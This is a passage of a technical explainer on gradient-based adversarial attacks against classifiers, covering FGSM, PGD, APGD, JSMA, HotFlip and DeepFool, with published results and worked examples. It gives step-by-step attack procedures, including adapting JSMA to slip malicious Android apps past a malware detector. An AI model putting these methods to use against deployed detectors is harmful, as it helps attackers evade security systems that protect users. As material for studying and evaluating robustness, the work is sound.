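Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the method's success to networks being nearly linear, which lets many invisible changes add up. A comparison with random noise shows how much the direction matters. If all d entries of the gradient have magnitude m, the sign step raises the score by ε·m·d. A random pattern of +ε and −ε changes the score by zero on average and typically by about ε·m·√d in either direction, because most of the changes cancel. The sign step is therefore √d times as effective, or 28 times for an MNIST digit and about 518 times for an input to Inception v3.

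Consistent with this, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained on images with random noise of ±ε in every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of fast-gradient-sign images, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% for a classifier trained without noise. Training on fast-gradient-sign images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

They also drew the stronger conclusion that a perturbation only has to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues later found evidence against this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Some of their successful perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient, although the linear approximation predicts that such perturbations would lower the loss. They also found that adversarial perturbations correlate less with the gradient at x as the perturbations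 get larger.

The attacker's gain from a single step does not grow in proportion to ε, because the loss is not linear over the whole budget. Kurakin and colleagues took one step towards the least likely class on Inception v3, and a change of two grey levels out of 255 cut its accuracy from 78.4% to 30.8%. A change of 16 grey levels, eight times as large, cut it only slightly further, to 29.5%.

The arithmetic of small changes still holds wherever the gradient stays roughly constant, but the gradient at x can be a poor guide even for changes well within the perturbation budget. This is compatible with the almost linear rise in the target logit that Carlini and Wagner measured along straight lines to adversarial images, because the gradient at x need not point along those lines.

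### Why one step often misses a chosen class

A single step that raises the target class's probability may raise a competing class's probability more. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this when they moved images of random noise a single step along the gradient of a chosen class's probability. On CIFAR-10, the step produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They expected lower rates on datasets with more classes, where a step is more likely to raise the wrong class's probability.

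The gradient can also change direction over the course of a step. Suppose we add a hidden unit to the three-class example, so that z_1 = 2x_1 + 3·ReLU(x_2 − 0.75). At x = (1, 0.5) the new unit outputs zero, so the logits and gradients are the same as before, and the attacker computes the same sign step, (−1, 1). But once x_2 passes 0.75, raising it further increases z_1 three times as fast as z_2. With ε = 0.7, the step ends at (0.3, 1) after clipping, where z_1 is 1.35 and z_2 is 1, so the network still predicts class 1. A single step in this direction now needs ε above 0.875 to change the prediction.

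Carlini and Wagner measured how much difference repetition makes to targeted attacks. They ran the one-step method with a range of ε values and counted a success if any value produced the target class, however visible the change. They did the same for a repeated version with steps of 1/256. The sizes in this 2016 table are L-infinity averages over the successful attacks.

| Dataset and target | One step: success | One step: size | Repeated steps: success | Repeated steps: size |
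|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random class | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, random class | 51% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.014 |
| ImageNet, random class | 2% | 0.064 | 99% | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, least likely class | 0% | none | 98% | 0.03 |

The ImageNet results are for 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. A single step of any size almost never reached the attacker's chosen class among the 999 wrong ones. For untargeted attacks on the same network, both methods succeeded on every image with an average change of 0.004, about one grey level. So the gradient at x was enough to leave the correct class, and the attacker needed new gradients only to reach a particular wrong class.

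### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended the fast gradient sign method by taking many small steps. The basic iterative method works as follows:

1. Start at the original image, x_0 = x.
2. Compute the gradient of L(x_n, y) at the current image x_n.
3. Add α · sign(∇L(x_n, y)), where the step size α is much smaller than ε.
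4. Clip every feature to within ε of its original value and to the range of valid pixels.
5. Repeat from the second instruction for a fixed number of steps.

With pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and took ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. For a budget of ε = 8, this means 10 steps, two more than it takes to reach the edge of the allowed region.

The same procedure succeeds on the modified three-class example, where a single step with the same budget failed. The attacker follows the gradient of p_2 with α = 0.1. Three steps lead to (0.7, 0.8), where the new unit is active and the derivative with respect to x_2 is now negative. The fourth step therefore lowers x_2 to 0.7, and the fifth raises it again, while x_1 falls by 0.1 at every step. After the seventh step, at (0.3, 0.8), z_1 is 0.75 and z_2 is 0.8, so the network predicts class 2.

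On ImageNet, the basic method often led to uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. Kurakin and colleagues designed the iterative least-likely-class method to produce more striking ones. Its target t is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability on the original image, and it stays fixed throughout. Each step subtracts α · sign(∇L(x_n, t)) and clips the result as before. The same procedure works with any other target class, which makes it the general targeted form of the method.

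In their training study, Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on Inception v3, with budgets in grey levels:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

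The percentages are the network's remaining accuracy, so any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. Repeating the step made little difference to the attack on the correct class, but an attacker aiming for a distant target could make use of the larger budgets.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained Inception v3 on one-step adversarial images. At ε = 16, the trained model correctly classified 73.9% of one-step adversarial images but only 1.5% of those made by taking repeated steps towards the least likely class. Resistance to a one-step attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

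### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues treated the repeated attack as a standard optimisation problem, to find the highest loss among all the allowed perturbations. Their method, projected gradient descent or PGD, is now the usual form of the attack. Under the L-infinity norm, one update is

x_{n+1} = Π(x_n + α · sign(∇L(x_n, y)))

Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, this is the same clipping as in the basic iterative method. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the normalised gradient instead of its sign. If the total perturbation δ is then longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε. (The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step.

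Mądry and colleagues started each run at a random point in the allowed region instead of at x. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual method, which is to add a random number between −ε and ε to every feature and then project. Different starting points can lead to different local maxima, so the attacker can restart the search several times and keep the best result. An image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

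To find out how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs for each image ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the region, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

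They used this result to train networks through adversarial training, in which the designer repeatedly runs the attack on the training images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. Their best networks in 2017 kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

If the step size α is too small for the number of steps, the attacker cannot cross the region. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a feature that starts at one edge needs eight steps to reach the other. If α is too large, the search jumps back and forth over the best points. In the modified three-class example, the smallest successful perturbation is just over 0.625, with x_2 near 0.75. With steps of 0.1, x_2 jumps from 0.7 to 0.8 and the attack needs a budget of 0.7. Steps of 0.01 reach class 2 with a budget of 0.63 but require 63 gradients.

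### The step-size rule of APGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size. They found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that steps that small do not improve the results either. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows. The attacker chooses only the total number of steps, N.

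APGD's first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range for each feature. After clipping, a sign step of this size takes every feature to one end of its range, so the search begins by jumping between distant corners of the region. Each update also uses momentum. APGD computes the ordinary projected step, moves 75% of the way there, adds 25% of the previous move, and projects again.

At certain checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. For N = 100, Croce and Hein's formula puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the decisions become more frequent as the search goes on. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

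- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The algorithm kept the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition stops the search from cycling among the same points. After every halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far, using the smaller steps.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and the initial step size is 16/255. The loss must rise in at least 17 of the first 22 steps for the step size to stay the same. If the search fails this test at each of the first four checkpoints, the step size is 1/255 from step 71 onwards. On a network where large steps keep raising the loss, the step size stays large for longer.

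Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Using the cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 classifiers. Most of the exceptions were networks with gradient masking, where very large fixed steps worked best. On average, APGD left 54.00% accuracy, slightly less than the 54.84% left by the strongest single version of PGD. APGD's main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to find a good step size for each network. Changing the loss made a larger difference, and APGD left 48.53% accuracy with the best loss in the comparison.

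### What repeated attacks achieve today

Two versions of APGD, which differ in their loss, make up half of AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that RobustBench uses to rank classifiers. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published classifiers in 2020, and all but two had lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the RobustBench results for 186 adversarially trained classifiers. The newest of them date from 2024.

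| Dataset and budget | Classifiers | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the L-infinity group correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The attack therefore changes the network's answer on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network of the same architecture first on CIFAR-10.) Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, so an attacker who needs one particular class can expect to succeed less often.

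Accuracy also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a smaller CIFAR-10 network. After adversarial training with ten-step PGD, the network's accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. After FreeAT, a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, its accuracy was 40.23% at 8/255 and 0% at 16/255.

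Without adversarial training, networks usually do far worse. Zou and colleagues found that PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary six-layer CIFAR-10 network to 5%. When they trained the same architecture by reinforcement learning, its accuracy under PGD was 56%. However, adversarial images made on an ordinary network still fooled it, which is a sign of gradient masking. Yu and colleagues warn that PGD with the cross-entropy loss often overestimates robustness because rounding errors distort the gradients it follows.

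## Choosing a few features to change: the Jacobian saliency map

Projected gradient descent usually changes almost every pixel, but an attacker with an L0 budget has to choose a few. Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in 2015 to choose those pixels. Researchers already used saliency maps to show which pixels a network's prediction depends on. JSMA adapts these maps to score each pixel by how much changing it would help reach the target class.

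### One map for raising features, another for lowering them

Let f_1 to f_K be the network's outputs, which can be either logits or probabilities. For each feature i, the attacker needs two numbers from column i of the Jacobian:

a_i = ∂f_t/∂x_i and b_i = Σ_{k≠t} ∂f_k/∂x_i

Here a_i is the rate at which the target's output rises when the feature rises, and b_i is the same rate for the sum of all the other outputs. An attacker who intends to raise features wants a_i to be positive and b_i to be negative, so the map for increasing features is

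S⁺_i = a_i · |b_i| if a_i > 0 and b_i < 0, and 0 otherwise

An attacker who intends to lower features wants the opposite signs:

S⁻_i = |a_i| · b_i if a_i < 0 and b_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

The score is a product, so it is zero for a feature that strongly raises the target's output but leaves the sum of the other outputs unchanged. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless wrote that a feature with a high score will raise the target's output, lower the other outputs significantly, or both.

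### Pairs of pixels and the search loop

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both sign conditions, so they scored pairs instead. For pixels p and q, the attacker adds the two target derivatives and the two sums for the other classes, and the score for raising both pixels is

S⁺_pq = (a_p + a_q) · |b_p + b_q| if a_p + a_q > 0 and b_p + b_q < 0, and 0 otherwise

One pixel can then make up for a small flaw in the other. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each breaks one condition, so each scores zero on its own. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a score of 26.55.

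The attack on a digit image works as follows:

1. Compute a_i and b_i for every pixel of the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels in the search set, which at the start contains all 784, and take the best pair.
3. Change both pixels by θ. With θ = +1, they become white.
4. Remove from the search set any changed pixel that is now fully black or fully white.
5. Repeat until the network outputs t, the number of changed pixels reaches a cap, or the search set is empty.

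The search never backtracks. A pixel that the attacker has turned white stays white, even if later changes make it unnecessary.

### The digit experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a network based on LeNet, an early convolutional design for reading digits. The network classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They first took one image of each digit and set no limit on the number of changed pixels. The attack made the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, whether it raised or lowered pixel values.

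The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and targeted all nine wrong digits for each image, for a total of 270,000 attempts. Each attack raised pixels by θ = +1 and could change at most 14.5% of them, or 56 pairs. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. Success rates on the three sets differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so it made almost no difference whether an image had been used in training.

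Lowering pixel values worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changing 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggested that removing pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. Another likely reason is that most pixels in MNIST images are already black and can't be lowered.

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy starting points for the attack, while 1 and 7 were the hardest targets to reach. Papernot and colleagues tracked the probabilities during the attacks and found that difficult cases needed more changes to leave the original class, but then about as many as the other cases to reach the target. The first saliency map gave a good indication of the difficulty, since the attack had to change more pixels when fewer pairs had a score above zero.

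To test whether people could still read the altered digits, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants said whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The altered digits stayed legible, but participants did not have to say whether an image looked tampered with, and thirty-two white specks are easy to see on a black background.

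### What the score measures

The scores mean different things for probabilities and for logits. The rows of J_p add up to zero, so b_i = −a_i for every feature. The two sign conditions are then the same condition, and the product is

S_i = (∂p_t/∂x_i)²

The attacker raises a feature if the derivative of p_t with respect to it is positive and lowers it if the derivative is negative. The saliency map therefore ranks features by the size of their entries in ∇p_t. Computing ∇p_t takes one backward pass, and the other rows of the Jacobian aren't needed.

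Scoring features in pairs doesn't add much either. The score of a pair is (a_p + a_q)², so the best pair to raise is the two features with the largest derivatives, which the attacker can find in one pass through the list.

With logits, the attacker has to compute a_i and b_i separately, which takes two backward passes. Papernot and colleagues used logits because the softmax produced extreme derivative values, which made the saliency maps less accurate. They also noted that the sign conditions are needed with logits, since raising one logit doesn't necessarily lower the others.

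The weakness of the logit version is that b_i gives every class other than the target the same weight. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the logit of the least likely class by 15. The attack will not raise this pixel, even though the least likely class may have almost no chance of being predicted.

The three-class example shows what can go wrong. At x = (1, 0.5), the network predicts class 1 and the attacker wants class 2. The column of J_z for x_1 is (2, 0, −1), so a_1 = 0 and b_1 = 1. The column for x_2 is (0, 1, −1), so a_2 = 1 and b_2 = −1.

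| Change | Score from logits | Score from probabilities | Change needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x_2 | 1 | 0.023 | 1.5 |
| Lower x_1 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.75 |

Lowering x_1 is the better choice, but z_2 does not depend on x_1, so the first factor of the logit score makes the score zero however fast z_1 falls. An attacker who uses the logit map for increasing features can only raise x_2 and gets stuck at (1, 1), like the attacker who follows ∇z_2. The logit map for decreasing features is zero for both features and for the pair. An attacker who uses probabilities lowers x_1 to 0, where the logits are 0, 0.5 and −0.5, and the network predicts class 2.

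### The cost of the pair search

The number of backward passes does not depend on the number of features, d, but the number of pairs is d(d − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of d. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs, and an attack that runs to the 14.5% cap scores about 15 million. Papernot and colleagues considered larger groups of pixels but noted that they would take more computation. An MNIST image has about 80 million groups of three pixels.

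An input to Inception v3 has 268,203 features, which form about 36 billion pairs, and the attacker has to search them all again at every step. At a billion pairs per second, each step would take 36 seconds, and an attack that changed 400 features, two at a time, would take two hours. Carlini and Wagner said JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it needed this much computation. They also found that its success rate fell dramatically without the search over pairs, so they recorded it as failing on every image.

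They also recorded zero for the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, but that version does not need to search the pairs, because the two largest derivatives always make the best pair. The zero therefore reflects how the software searched and does not measure how well the probability gradient would have worked on ImageNet.

Even with logits, the attacker can skip many pairs. If two other features each have a larger a and a more negative b than feature p, the best pair to raise cannot include p, because replacing p with one of those two would increase both factors of the score. How much work this saves depends on the image and the network.

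### How many pixels are really necessary

Carlini and Wagner compared both versions of JSMA with their own L0 attack on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They set no cap on the number of changes. The numbers are average L0 sizes for successful attacks.

| Dataset and target class | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 20 | 17 | 8.5 |
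| MNIST, random | 56 | 45 | 16 |
| MNIST, hardest | 180 | 100 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 20 | 25 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 58 | 110 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 150 | 240 | 24 |

Every attack in the table had a 100% success rate except JSMA with logits on the hardest MNIST targets, which succeeded 98% of the time. But JSMA changed two to ten times as many features as necessary.

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them two at a time, judging each pair by the derivatives at the current image. Carlini and Wagner instead start by allowing every pixel to change and run an L2 attack to find an adversarial image. They multiply each pixel's change by its derivative at that image to estimate how much the pixel contributes. They then permanently return the pixel that contributes least to its original value and run the L2 attack again on the rest, repeating until the attack can no longer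 find an adversarial image. They therefore judge each pixel while the other changes are in place, and the pixels that remain can take any shade.

Both groups also started from a black image and changed it so that the network classified it as each digit in turn. Papernot and colleagues could clearly recognise a 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the images made with JSMA. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed smaller changes, and none of the digits were recognisable in its images.

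On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. It changed an average of 48 pixels when untargeted, 410 (less than half a percent of the image) when the target class was random, and 5,200 when the target was the least likely class. Carlini and Wagner also made a version of JSMA that ran 50 times faster, and on the smaller datasets their own attack took 2 to 10 times as long as this version.

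In the table, JSMA needed fewer changes with probabilities on MNIST but fewer with logits on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear which is better. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, found a much larger difference on MNIST. For the easiest target class, they needed 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits, compared with 17 and 20 in Carlini and Wagner's tests. On CIFAR-10, Wiyatno and Xu needed 15.5 and 42.2. Networks that make the same predictions can have different logit gradients, so results may well vary between equally accurate networks.

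### Maximal, weighted and Taylor maps

In the original attack, the attacker has to choose a target class and decide in advance whether to raise or lower pixel values. Wiyatno and Xu's maximal version removes both decisions. It scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then makes the change with the highest score. The change is meant to lower the output of the class with that score if the class is correct, and to raise it otherwise. The attack ends as soon as the network gives any wrong answer.

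This version uses the Jacobian's rows separately, so the attacker does need about K backward passes at each step. With probabilities, the score is again a square, and the attack picks the class and pair with the largest predicted change in probability. On MNIST it needed to change 14.1 pixels, against 17.9 for ordinary JSMA with the easiest target. On CIFAR-10, however, it needed 19.1 against 15.5, so choosing the largest predicted change at each step does not necessarily lead to the fewest changed pixels.

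Wiyatno and Xu also tried smaller steps. With θ = 0.1 and no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.5, the maximal attack on MNIST changed 31.5 pixels on average, about twice as many as with full steps, but the average L2 size of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

The weighted version deals with the equal treatment of all competing classes. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, consider an image with probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first three classes and zero for the rest, with class 2 as the target. The classes at zero cannot fall any further, and class 3 can hardly fall, so the attacker should concentrate on class 1. Combey and colleagues therefore multiply each competing logit's derivative by that class's probability:

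b_i = Σ_{k≠t} p_k ∂z_k/∂x_i

They justify the weights with the derivative of the target's log-probability, which in this notation is

∂log p_t/∂x_i = (1 − p_t) a_i − b_i

The formula for the derivative subtracts b_i from a_i, so the derivative is large when a_i is large and b_i is very negative. Combey and colleagues instead multiply the two numbers, as Papernot and colleagues did. In the three-class example, their weighted score is 0.024 for raising x_2 and still zero for lowering x_1. Lowering x_1 is the better choice, and the size of the derivative reflects this: it is 1.572 for x_1 and 0.846 for x_2.

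Combey and colleagues' Taylor version also accounts for how far a feature can still move. It multiplies both a_i and b_i by 1 − x_i, the room left above the current value, so a single feature's score contains the square of the room. If two features have the same derivatives, one at 0.2 scores 64 times as high as one at 0.9. The best L0 step under a linear approximation also depends on the room, but the attacker multiplies by it only once.

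On the test images that the networks classified correctly, Combey and colleagues obtained these results, with the same limit on the number of steps for all three attacks:

| Dataset and measure | JSMA | Weighted | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, features changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10, success | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, features changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

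JSMA's success rate on MNIST is about 10 percentage points lower than in the original experiment, although the network has the same basic design. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to their network's higher accuracy. On a second network they trained, which had a test accuracy of 98.94%, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts and the new versions in more than 99.5%. A success rate for JSMA therefore reflects the particular network as much as the attack.

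The new versions still search over pairs, so they have the same difficulty with large images. They save time by needing fewer steps. For 1,000 MNIST images attacked one at a time, JSMA took 3,964 seconds and the Taylor version 2,797. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack still changed fewer features, 24.97 on average for 100 CIFAR-10 images, but it took about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial images, while the weighted and Taylor versions took 100 seconds.

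### Features that change only in jumps

JSMA takes large steps, usually turning a pixel fully white. Some features don't allow smaller steps. For example, an app either requests a permission or doesn't, and a letter in a text either is an "a" or isn't. The network still has derivatives with respect to these features because its formula accepts any real number as input, but the derivatives describe the effect of a very small change, which the attacker cannot make.

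The modified three-class example shows how this can mislead. Its extra hidden unit adds 3·ReLU(x_2 − 0.75) to z_1. At x = (1, 0.5), the derivative of the margin z_2 − z_1 with respect to x_2 is 1, and raising x_2 by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.1. If x_2 can only jump to 1, the derivative predicts a rise of 0.5, but the margin falls by 0.25 because the hidden unit switches on during the jump. In a smooth network, the error of the linear prediction grows roughly with the square of the step for small steps. An attacker can take smaller steps when changing pixels, but with binary features can recompute the gradient only after a whole jump.

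### Malware and added features

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted JSMA to Android apps. They represented each app as a long list of zeros and ones showing whether it has certain properties, such as using a particular system call. They found no publicly available neural network that detected malware from such features, so they trained their own on DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 apps, over 5,000 of them malicious. Their classifiers were up to 97% accurate.

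Removing a feature might break the malware, so Grosse and colleagues only allowed additions. These had to be entries in the app's manifest, a file packaged with its code, and could not interfere with how the app works. At each step, the attacker computes the derivative of the probability of "benign" with respect to each feature, then adds the allowed, absent feature with the largest derivative. The attack stops when the network classifies the app as benign, when the number of additions reaches a limit, or when no allowed feature has a positive derivative.

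The saliency map is much simpler here than for images. There are only two classes, so one row of J_p is the negative of the other. Adding an absent feature changes it from 0 to 1, so the room to change is always 1 and the derivative is the predicted change. With this method, Grosse and colleagues got up to 85% of the malicious apps past the classifier. Reducing the number of features the classifier used did not protect it and sometimes made the attack easier. Retraining on adversarial apps helped most of the networks.

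These results are for small networks from 2016 and features that an attacker can add freely. Attackers who alter the program file itself have less freedom. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) that these attackers typically alter or insert bytes that have no effect on the program.

### Swapping letters and words

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose which letters of a text to change. A character-level classifier represents each character by a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, where the entry for the actual symbol is 1 and the others are 0. To replace an "a" with a "b", the attacker changes the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "b" from 0 to 1. The linear approximation therefore predicts that the loss will rise by

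∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

where both derivatives belong to the position of the swap. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivatives for every symbol at every position, so the attacker can rank all single swaps. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible swaps, and measuring their exact effects would take a forward pass for each.

To combine several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each step. They compute a new gradient for each of these texts and add the predicted rise in loss from the next swap to the total so far. With b = 10 and up to 20 swaps in the 200-character text, this takes about 200 forward passes and as many backward passes. A beam search with exact losses would take about 2.8 million forward passes. Each forward pass also shows whether the predicted class has changed. With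 a little more computation, the attacker could run forward passes on the best few candidates at each step and correct the ranking.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday changed the classifier's prediction from World news (57% probability) to Science and Technology (95%). By changing at most 10% of the characters, they made the classifier give a wrong class a probability of at least 0.9 on more than 90% of the texts. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

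Swapping whole words is harder because a single word can change the meaning of a sentence. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore only allowed swaps between words with similar internal representations and the same part of speech, and did not replace very common words. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial sentences, 2% of the number the classifier had labelled correctly. *OutFlip* (2021) adapts the word-level method to help a system detect unknown requests, by generating sentences outside the topics the system was built for.

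Predictions from a single gradient are even less reliable when the attacker makes several swaps at once, because each prediction assumes that the rest of the text stays the same. To save time in adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues still computed only one gradient for each training text and made all the highest-ranked swaps together. This training reduced the success rate of the beam search from 98.16% to 69.32%. They attributed the remaining vulnerability mainly to the beam search being stronger than the attack used in training, because it computes new gradients after every swap.

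## Solving for the smallest change that reaches a chosen output

The attacks so far use the gradient to choose a direction and a budget or stopping rule to set the distance. An attacker can also use the Jacobian to estimate the distance. Near x, any condition on the logits becomes a linear equation or inequality in the perturbation δ, and the attacker can solve for the smallest δ that satisfies it.

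### The distance to one boundary

Suppose the network predicts class y and the attacker considers a single rival, class k. The two classes tie where their logits are equal. If we replace both logits with their linear approximations at x, the condition for a tie is

w · δ = z_y − z_k, where w = ∇z_k − ∇z_y

The right-hand side is the gap that the attacker has to close, and w is the difference between two rows of J_z. As with a linear classifier, the shortest L2 step runs along w and has length (z_y − z_k)/‖w‖₂:

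δ = w · (z_y − z_k)/‖w‖₂²

For another norm, the attacker divides the gap by the dual norm of w, the largest value that w · δ can take when δ has size 1. For the L-infinity norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries of w. For the L1 norm, which measures δ by the sum of its absolute entries, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of w, because the attacker does best by changing only one feature.

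In the three-class example, at x = (1, 0.5), the gap between classes 1 and 2 is 1.5 and w is (−2, 1). For classes 1 and 3, the gap is 3.5 and w is (−3, −1).

| Norm | Distance to class 2 | Distance to class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.671 | 3.5/√10 ≈ 1.107 |
| L-infinity | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | 3.5/4 = 0.875 |
| L1 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 3.5/3 ≈ 1.167 |

The L2 solution for class 2 is δ = (−0.6, 0.3), which leads to the tie at (0.4, 0.8).

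The closest other class may not be the one with the second-largest logit. For example, a class with a logit gap of 1 and a gradient difference of length 2 is 0.5 away, while a class with a gap of 3 and a gradient difference of length 10 is 0.3 away.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an untargeted attack from this formula. Let y be the class that the network predicts for the original image. The attack works as follows:

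1. Compute the logits and their input gradients at the current image.
2. For each rival class, divide its gap to class y by the length of the gradient difference.
3. Move to the linearised boundary of the class with the smallest result.
4. Repeat from the first instruction until the predicted class changes.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end on the boundary instead of beyond it.

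One step is enough for a linear classifier, but a nonlinear one may need more. In the modified example, a hidden unit adds 3·ReLU(x_2 − 0.75) to z_1. The first step again leads to (0.4, 0.8), but the hidden unit is active there, so z_1 is 0.95 and z_2 is 0.8. The gradient difference is now (−2, −2) and the remaining gap is 0.15, so the second step leads to (0.3625, 0.7625), where both logits are 0.7625. The total perturbation has length 0.689, and multiplying it by 1.02 moves the image into class 2.

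Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and the L-BFGS attack on six networks. They divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged the results. Four of the networks are shown here, with the time per image in brackets:

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
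| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not tested |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Its perturbations were slightly smaller than those of the L-BFGS attack and took far less time to find. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave that method one step size for each dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary. The sign step is also designed for the L-infinity norm, and when they measured perturbations in that norm instead, DeepFool's advantage shrank to a factor of about two to three.

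Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that the size of the perturbation matters when a network is trained on the perturbed images. Five extra rounds of training on DeepFool images barely changed the test error of the Network in Network model, from 11.5% to 11.2%. The same training on fast-gradient-sign images raised it to 21.2%. They attributed the rise to perturbations so large that the images no longer resembled real data.

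### How many rows the search needs

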